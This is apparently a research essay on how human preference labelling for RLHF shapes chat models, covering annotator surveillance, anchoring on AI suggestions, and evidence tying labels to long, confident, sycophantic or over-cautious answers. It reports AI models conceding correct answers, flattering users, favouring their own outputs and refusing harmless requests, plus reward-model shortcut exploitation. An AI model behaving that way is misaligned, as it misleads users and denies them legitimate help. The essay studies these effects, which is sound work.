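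Vendors therefore monitor annotators instead of checking their labels. Outsource Accelerator describes contractors who work under time-tracking software meant to stop them from using AI to critique AI. Bob's job at Outlier was to look for chatbots in screenshots that the program Hubstaff took at random intervals. Outlier has since published a notice about its own tool, dated August 2026. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises the notice. On monitored projects, the tool captures the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. The images can include other tabs and private notifications. Outlier deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and it may keep video for 90 days. An automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture.

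If monitoring software takes a screenshot every minute, a chatbot that is on screen for 15 seconds has about a one-in-four chance of being captured. An annotator who used one this way 20 times in a day would almost certainly be caught in at least one screenshot. Screenshots would not show a chatbot used on a phone, where an annotator could upload a photo of the task. Screen monitoring therefore probably deters casual use but misses people who hide it carefully, and nobody has published how many casual or careful users it catches.

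### The privacy complaints against Scale AI

On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, which owns Outlier, under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two went to Austria's regulator and one each to the regulators of France, Italy and the Netherlands. Each complaint concerns an individual Outlier worker. The complaints allege that third-party tracking tools ran while people worked, that Outlier made workers repeat biometric identity checks, and that Scale did not answer requests for personal data.

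noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* puts the platform's workforce at more than 900,000. The filings describe detailed records. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that the French complaint accuses an analytics service, Fullstory, of logging cursor movements and keyboard input, and that the filings Reuters reviewed mention as many as 19 trackers.

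Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent. It said it uses such tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. It described the screen recorder as a separate tool that contributors turn on themselves on some projects. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

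Popular AI points out that Outlier's screen-monitoring notice complicates the defence, because its legal basis under the GDPR is the company's legitimate interests rather than consent. Contributors may refuse the monitoring, but they can then do paid work only on projects that don't require it.

The complaints don't establish that Scale used the disputed trackers to look for AI use. The trackers might affect the labels mainly by changing who does the work. If people who value privacy refuse monitored projects, the labels for those projects will come from everyone else, and views on privacy could plausibly be correlated with views on how cautious a chatbot should be. This is a guess, but a vendor could check it by comparing the labels that people on monitored and unmonitored projects give to the same pairs.

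### How a suggested label changes a judgement

An annotator who sees a suggestion before forming a view may settle on it or near it, an effect called anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 labels on subjective text tasks. Some annotators saw a language model's suggested labels, and others worked alone. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but people felt more confident and adopted them often enough to significantly change the overall distribution of labels. Language models also appeared more accurate when scored against the assisted labels. A lab that collects human labels with a model's help therefore can't use them as an independent test of that model.

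Expertise offers some protection against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 images, 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
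| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Mammograms have correct classifications, and these doctors had trained for years to find them. An annotator choosing between a three-sentence answer and a page-long answer about ibuprofen has much less to rely on, so anchoring could be stronger there.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment closer to preference labelling, in which people chose between chatbot answers. When someone's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgement. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some had presumably overlooked a mistake that GPT-4 pointed out, while others may have been swayed by a fluent argument. The experiment can't distinguish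 between these explanations.

Copying a chatbot's answers, like other shared errors, can reverse the majority preference in the labels while increasing agreement between annotators. Suppose 60% of people prefer the short ibuprofen answer, A, but a chatbot always recommends the full page, B, and annotators follow it on half of their labels. A's share of the labels falls from 60% to 30%, while the rate at which two annotators agree rises from 52% to 58%.

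The reasons annotators write would also become more alike. In the Prolific trial, Veselovsky and colleagues scored summaries for homogeneity, or similarity to one another. Those that the classifier attributed to AI scored 45.6%, against 27.1% for the rest. If written reasons for preference labels converge in the same way, a lab that reads them to find out why annotators disagreed will find the chatbot's stock explanations instead.

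### Do models favour their own style?

If annotators copy a chatbot's answers, the reward model learns the chatbot's preferences as if they were people's, possibly including a preference for text like its own. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than human judges did. For Claude-v1, the difference was about 25 points, while GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers. The researchers considered their data too limited to determine whether the models were biased towards their own answers.

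In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) looked for a mechanism behind models' preference for their own writing. They had models summarise news articles, then asked each model to pick out its own summaries and judge which summaries were better. Without special training, GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of people and other models 73.5% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. Models favoured their own summaries more strongly as they got better at recognising them.

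A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on maths, factual questions and code, where the correct answer is known. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, and much of that preference was justified. But when a strong model had answered wrongly, it was also more likely than a weak one to prefer its own wrong answer. This happened less when the model reasoned at length before judging.

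In most RLHF comparisons, both answers come from the lab's own model, so an annotator's chatbot can't favour its own answer over another model's, but it can still favour the answer that sounds more like its own. A contractor who labels OpenAI's answers with ChatGPT's help would pull the next model towards the current one's style, and one who uses a rival's chatbot would pull it towards the rival's. The size of this effect in a real project is unknown, because these experiments measured models' judgements of finished texts, and none trained a chat model on secretly assisted labels.

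### When assistance improves the labels

People miss many flaws that a model can point out. OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) extended this to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic model found more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. It also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated flawless. The model sometimes invented bugs, but contractors who worked with it caught about as many real ones as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

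The critic model listed possible faults in an answer, and annotators then judged the answer themselves. This seems safer than having the model suggest a winner, since an annotator can check whether a line of code really fails. But the model still influences annotators through which faults it lists. A critic that lists omissions more readily than padding would lead annotators to favour longer answers, even if every criticism were true.

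Using AI when it is forbidden may also improve individual answers. Veselovsky and colleagues found that AI-written summaries on Prolific kept 40.1% of the keywords that carried essential information, compared with 31.2% for human ones. Asking people not to use AI reduced keyword retention by 6.2% among the summaries that looked human. The researchers caution against treating all AI use as cheating.

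Larger pipelines that combine people and models, such as the one behind Skywork-Reward-V2, have also done well. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a system to decide whether a person or a language model should label each pair of responses. The mix of labels produced a better reward model than either source alone. Prompts that raised a moderate safety concern were among those that benefited from human judgement.

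Replacing annotators altogether can work on some tasks. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained one summarising model on human preference labels and another on labels from a language model. People preferred the model trained on human labels to a baseline trained on neither 73% of the time, and the model trained on AI labels 71% of the time. They were evenly split when comparing the two directly. These results are averages over many summaries, so they don't show that the two models behaved alike or that they reflected a minority's preferences equally well.

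### Telling better judgement from copying

Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that annotators are judging better. Suppose they spot the better answer 70% of the time on their own, and an assistant is right 90% of the time. Annotators who copy it on half of the pairs reach 80%. So might annotators who check each suggestion and accept only what they can confirm. The difference appears when the assistant is wrong:

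| Annotators | Correct when the assistant is right | Correct when it is wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Copy the assistant on half of the pairs | 85% | 35% | 80% |
| Check each suggestion | 81% | 70% | 80% |

A lab could run this test on pairs where one answer contains a known error. It would show some annotators no suggestion, some a correct one and some a deliberately wrong one, and keep the resulting labels out of training. If accuracy falls far below 70% among annotators shown wrong suggestions, they are relying on the assistant in place of their own judgement.

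Matters of taste need a different measure, because there is no correct answer to score against. Here the lab could randomly vary which answer the assistant recommends. If annotators follow it on a share $f$ of pairs and otherwise choose as they would have done alone, then

$$P(A \mid \text{assistant suggests A}) - P(A \mid \text{assistant suggests B}) = f$$

If the suggestion has no influence, the difference is zero. At $f = 0.5$, the ibuprofen example gives 80% for A under one suggestion and 30% under the other, although the annotators' own preference is 60%. A shift isn't always bad, since the assistant might raise a consideration that the annotator would accept on reflection. To check, the lab could ask the same annotators again some weeks later without a suggestion. It would need a comparison group that never saw one, because people change about a third of such choices anyway.

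Hidden use is harder to test, since the lab doesn't control what the chatbot recommends. A vendor could mix in pairs where popular chatbots reliably miss an error that careful people catch. If careful annotators get each pair wrong 10% of the time and those who copy a chatbot get it wrong 90% of the time, flagging anyone who gets at least three of five wrong would catch 99% of the copiers and wrongly accuse fewer than 1% of the careful annotators. But these pairs become scarcer with each generation of models, and they don't exist for matters of taste, because a person may sincerely prefer the response the chatbot recommends.

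## Which behaviours of trained models have been traced to the annotation pipeline?

No published experiment has fully traced a chat model's behaviour to a vendor, a contract term or a written guideline. A full trace would have to show that some feature of the pipeline, such as a time limit, changes the labels, that the changed labels change the reward model, and that the reward model changes how the chat model answers. The best evidence for each link comes from changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. Finding that annotators like long answers and that chatbots write them is weaker evidence, because the two could have separate causes.

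The demographic experiments by Ali and colleagues come closest to tracing model behaviour to the annotation pipeline, since they changed who rated the answers and then measured the trained models. But they didn't vary the rules that raters worked under. Most other research starts with a finished set of labels.

| Behaviour | Pipeline rule changes labels | Labels change reward model | Reward model changes answers |
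|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | not tested | shown | shown |
| Confident tone | not tested | correlation only | preliminary |
| Agreeing with the user | not tested | shown with artificial pairs | mixed results |
| Overused words | not tested | not tested | before-and-after comparison only |
| Refusing or complying | companies' remarks only | shown | reported separately |

### Long answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, applied RLHF to a small Llama model with three sets of preferences, only one of which came from human annotators. In that set, WebGPT, annotators chose between answers to general questions. In the second, the preferred technical answer was the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange. In the third, RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, with instructions to make one worse.

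| Source of labels | Longer answer wins | Correlation of score with length | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

WebGPT's annotators preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet training more than doubled the length of the model's output. The penalty for diverging from the original model helps explain this. If length were all that mattered, that preference would give the longer answer a score 0.23 higher. At the researchers' usual penalty strength of 0.04, the exact solution to the training objective would then make the longer of two initially equally likely answers about 300 times as likely as the shorter one. At a strength of 0.12, it would be about 7 times as likely. Real training doesn't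 reach these figures, but the stronger penalty did reduce the average answer from 230 tokens to 120.

The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, language-model judges preferred the resulting model to the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges may themselves have favoured length. But when the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original model, it won only 48% of the time, so the judges did not prefer answers just for being longer.

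The best evidence that preference labels cause the growth in response length comes from rebalancing them. Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often. On Stack Exchange, the correlation between the reward model's score and answer length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The chat model then averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and judges preferred it to the ordinary RLHF model 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, which suggests that it had mostly learned length.

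It is unclear why WebGPT's annotators favoured long answers. They may have been hurried or influenced by their guidelines, or the longer answers may have been better. Answers also grew longer when models were trained on upvotes or machine-generated preference pairs, so a model can become wordy without a vendor's involvement.

### Where reward models and people disagree

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether reward models favour certain features more than people do. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with those of four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork collection.

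On average, a feature's presence had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Some of this disagreement comes from the small panels. If 70% of people preferred one answer in every pair, the majority of a three-person panel would still favour the other answer 22% of the time, and a perfect reward model would appear to be wrong on those pairs.

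In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time when only one answer had any. A slight preference for jargon in the labels may therefore have become much stronger in the reward model. People in the experiment liked lists about as much as the models did, so the models hadn't exaggerated that preference, even though when only one answer had a list, it won 89.5% of the time with the models and 65.5% in the labels.

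Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models with extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was the rejected one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length, and it rose slightly for lists and flattery. The retrained models chose the exaggerated version less often for all five features. For lists and flattery this was an overcorrection, because the original models hadn't chosen the exaggerated version more often than people did. Scores on the RewardBench benchmark barely changed. This is direct evidence that changing the labels changes the reward model, though the researchers didn't train a chat model with the retrained reward models. It is weaker evidence about annotators, because the Skywork collection mixes human labels with data that language models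 helped to produce.

### Confident answers that hide errors

Annotators miss more factual errors in answers that sound confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and hid the instruction from the crowdworkers who marked errors in the answers. The researchers also checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

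Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. A confident tone may raise scores, or people may hear confidence in answers they already think are good. In a separate analysis, a factual error lowered the overall score much less than a refusal did.

The evidence that this reaches a trained model is thin. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models they tested at the same level of quality. They call the result preliminary, and Llama 2 differed from the other models in many other ways. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can make wrong answers more persuasive, but the labels in their experiment didn't come from hurried annotators.

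*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) identified a possible source of overconfidence in Anthropic's widely used HH-RLHF dataset. It estimated that expressing uncertainty or deflecting a question lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 14 percentage points, after accounting for length. The paper connects this to earlier research in which training on HH-RLHF made models more overconfident. Annotators may have been right to dislike evasive answers, but a reward model could learn from their choices to penalise all expressions of doubt.

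### Agreeing with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that all five chat models tested adjusted their answers to suit the user. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged a correct answer. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer.

To test whether preference labels encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model used these features to predict which answer the annotator had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

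Agreement with the user was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer annotators preferred, though not always the top one. Annotators also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The analysis can't show why annotators favoured agreement, since they may prefer an agreeable answer because it is polite or because the user is right.

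Next, the researchers tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and weren't the users being agreed with, so their mistakes probably came more from lack of knowledge than from a liking for flattery.

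This reward model had mixed effects on behaviour. When Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one it scored highest, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but all were present before it began, so earlier training must have contributed. The researchers argue that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy would have removed it.

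Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the more flattering version of an answer only about half the time, which complicates the idea that annotators want flattery. The Skywork reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. They chose it even less often after retraining on extra pairs in which the flattering answer was always labelled as the worse one, so labels can change how a reward model treats flattery. But the researchers chose those labels, so this result doesn't show what reward models learn from annotators' own choices.

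### "Delve" and other overused words

After ChatGPT's release, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" became far more common in scientific abstracts. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts and found 21 words that had suddenly become popular without an obvious scientific reason and that ChatGPT used more than people did.

A popular explanation for models' overuse of words such as "delve" is that labs hired annotators in countries such as Nigeria, where these words are supposedly common in formal English. Researchers checked a collection of regional varieties of English and found no sign that any variety used the words especially often, but the collection is small, with about a million words for most varieties. An experiment on readers' preferences was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to have become suspicious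 of "delve".

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared how two versions of Llama 3.2 continued 9,853 abstracts. One was the base model, and the other had been through instruction tuning and preference training. The trained version used "underscore" 29 times as often as the base model. It used "nuanced" 84 times as often, but that figure is very uncertain because the base model used the word only once or twice.

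They then recruited 400 people from English-speaking countries in Africa and Southeast Asia, to resemble the workforce that AI companies often use. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one of which had more of the words that the trained model favoured. After excluding people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, the researchers were left with 4,039 choices. Participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically significant preference.

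This supports the idea that annotators' taste in words could affect a model, but nobody trained a model on the choices. The study also had no comparison group from elsewhere, so the preference may have nothing to do with region. The researchers had removed abstracts containing any of the 21 best-known words, so the experiment doesn't test "delve" itself. If preferences with odds of 1.1 to 1 caused a 29-fold increase, training must have amplified them greatly.

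### Refusals and caution

Different groups of people can push a model in opposite directions on refusals. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points among visitors to LMArena, the public comparison site. Many of the refused requests were for toxic content. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance by 14 points. PRISM's participants disliked both answers that declined to give any opinion on a controversial topic and answers that took a firm side.

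Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the LMArena votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. It scored 8.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. They then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs that most clearly set a refusal against a harmful answer. After retraining, the model scored 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other kinds of question. This is strong evidence that a small set of labels can control how a reward model treats refusals. They didn't train a chat model, but they cite earlier work in which RLHF on these votes made models less safe.

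The contrast between datasets doesn't show that guidelines caused the difference. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers and LMArena's volunteers saw different prompts and answers, and had different reasons for taking part.

OpenAI has more directly linked its models' caution to its instructions for labelers, though it hasn't published a test of the link. Its GPT-4 technical report (2023) acknowledged that underspecified instructions can lead to unwanted behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or hedging too much. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), also from OpenAI, described how some annotators ranking replies to messages about self-harm favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help people in other countries. A clearer rule might have prevented this, but comparing these annotators with each other could have missed it.

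### Adding errors on purpose

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) deliberately corrupted labels for summaries and dialogue to measure the effect on the trained model. Raising the share of wrong labels by 10 percentage points could lower the model's win rate by 30 points. Filtering out pairs on which a model had low confidence reduced the harm from some kinds of noise.

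This result is more alarming than Wu's, in which swapping 10% of labels at random barely changed a reward model's accuracy. Both results can hold because Wu measured how well a reward model ranked pairs, while Gao and colleagues measured the answers of a model after training. Small changes in the scores can matter more once training optimises against them, so a lab that checks only its reward model's accuracy may underestimate the damage.

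However, a win rate doesn't show which priorities have changed, so it can't distinguish noise that makes a model worse at everything from a shared error that makes it too cautious. The reversed LMArena votes are more informative about learned values because the researchers chose labels that all concerned one behaviour and then measured that behaviour. A similar experiment could imitate a pipeline fault, for example by reversing labels only where a hurried annotator would have missed a warning near the end of an answer.

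### Reading the preferences in a dataset

A lab could look for unwanted preferences in its data before training. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* proposes comparing datasets by size, label noise and information content, but these measures don't describe what the annotators liked. Two newer tools are designed to describe those preferences in words.

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) ask a language model to suggest principles that would explain the choice in each pair, such as "select the more polite output". They group similar principles, keep one from each group and test how often each remaining principle predicts the recorded choices. The best predictors form a short "constitution". They then check whether a language model following this constitution can reproduce labels it hasn't seen.

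In one test, the researchers reversed every label in a set of ordinary human preferences. A language model without a constitution matched 27% of the reversed labels, and one given a constitution derived from 65 examples matched 66%, so the tool had recovered preferences that the model wouldn't have guessed. But several constitutions can fit the same labels, and a principle that predicts annotators' choices may not be the reason for them. By default, the tool also drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, so it could miss a rare but serious safety problem.

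*What's In My Human Feedback?* presents a tool that identifies how paired answers differ before using annotators' choices between them. It converts both answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtracts one list from the other, and breaks the difference down into 32 recurring features, of which about four apply to a typical pair. A language model names each feature. The tool then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

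These few features captured about two-thirds of a full reward model's advantage over guessing. When annotators explained a choice in writing, the explanation matched at least one active feature 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features. Movva and colleagues also report that they found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, including the dislike of refusals on LMArena, which the older tool missed.

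In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centre or left. The annotators were probably penalising answers for bringing up sustainability when nobody had asked about it, rather than objecting to the subject itself. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalise the subject even when a user does ask about it.

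### Other possible causes

These behaviours have several possible causes besides preference labels. Of these, pre-training text seems the least likely to explain the vocabulary. Juzek and Ward found the 21 words much less often in news, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, and the words became common in Llama only after later training. That training also included example answers for the model to imitate, so it could have learned the words from those rather than from comparisons. Pre-training and example answers are more plausible causes of sycophancy, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning.

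AI feedback may make models more sycophantic than feedback from human annotators does. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, the models chose the more flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Repeated rounds of AI feedback can also move a model away from the preferences it started with. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes methods in which a model writes new answers, a reward model or the model itself labels them, and training repeats. The mix of qualities favoured in the answers, such as clarity or conciseness, moved further from the original mix with each round. Annotators took no part in these rounds, so a behaviour that becomes stronger late in training may be weak evidence about the annotators.

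Users' own ratings are another source, and the best-known example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The update made ChatGPT flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and it believed the new signal had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

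The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release checks and released the update. It said other changes in the update may also have contributed, but didn't publish an experiment separating their effects. Still, OpenAI did identify a change in the training signal and a change in behaviour, and neither required a vendor. It didn't say how much of its main signal came from paid annotators, so the episode doesn't show that their labels had restrained the model.

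In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.17 million answers on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. When they asked language models to write answers that would attract more votes, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. The answers that actually attracted votes stood out more for emotion and memorable expression. Although public votes aren't the same as ratings of private conversations, this difference suggests that training a model on users' votes would produce a different style from training it on AI feedback.

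Over-optimisation, in which training pushes a model too far towards whatever its reward model favours, mainly amplifies annotators' influence. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes how a reward model can rely on length, tone or agreement because these happened to accompany good answers in its training data. It then misjudges new answers where the connection no longer holds. The labels create the initial preference, and the training method determines how far the model takes it. In Singhal and colleagues' experiment, a stronger penalty nearly halved the length of the answers with the same WebGPT labels, so it would be unfair to blame annotators for the full length of the original answers.

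### Why pooled labels hide their source

Even if a lab knows that its labels caused a behaviour, it may not be able to say whose labels they were. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer in 56% of a lab's comparisons. Every vendor's workers might have done so at that rate. Or one vendor, with 20% of the labels, might have workers who choose it 80% of the time, while everyone else is evenly split:

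$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.56$$

If the vendors judged similar pairs, the reward model would learn much the same preference in both cases. The lab could solve the problem in the second case by correcting one vendor's instructions, but that would achieve little in the first.

Retraining a model without one vendor's labels can mislead as a test of whether that vendor caused a behaviour. If two vendors each supply half of the labels and both favour long answers 56% of the time, removing either vendor's labels still leaves a 56% majority for long answers. The model therefore stays wordy, and neither vendor appears responsible.

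Records of which vendor produced each label would help, but vendors often receive different work. One might supply lawyers for long legal answers while another supplies general annotators for casual conversation. If one vendor's annotators prefer long answers more often, the cause could be the prompts, the people or the guidelines. Meta's remark that data from different vendors led to different model performance has the same limitation. The effect of guidelines is even harder to isolate, because a lab may revise them in the same week that it starts giving annotators a new model's answers.

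Combining public datasets makes a model's behaviour harder to trace. A flippant joke makes an answer more likely to be preferred in LMArena and Reddit data, but less likely in HH-RLHF. A model trained on all three might be moderately humorous, or joke only in response to certain kinds of prompt, and nobody could tell from its answers which dataset was responsible.

Because each label in Community Alignment carries an anonymous annotator number, Movva and colleagues could estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs to bullet points, although the group as a whole strongly preferred bullet points. A lab could compare vendors or versions of its guidelines in the same way if it recorded both with each label and randomly assigned some of the same pairs to each.
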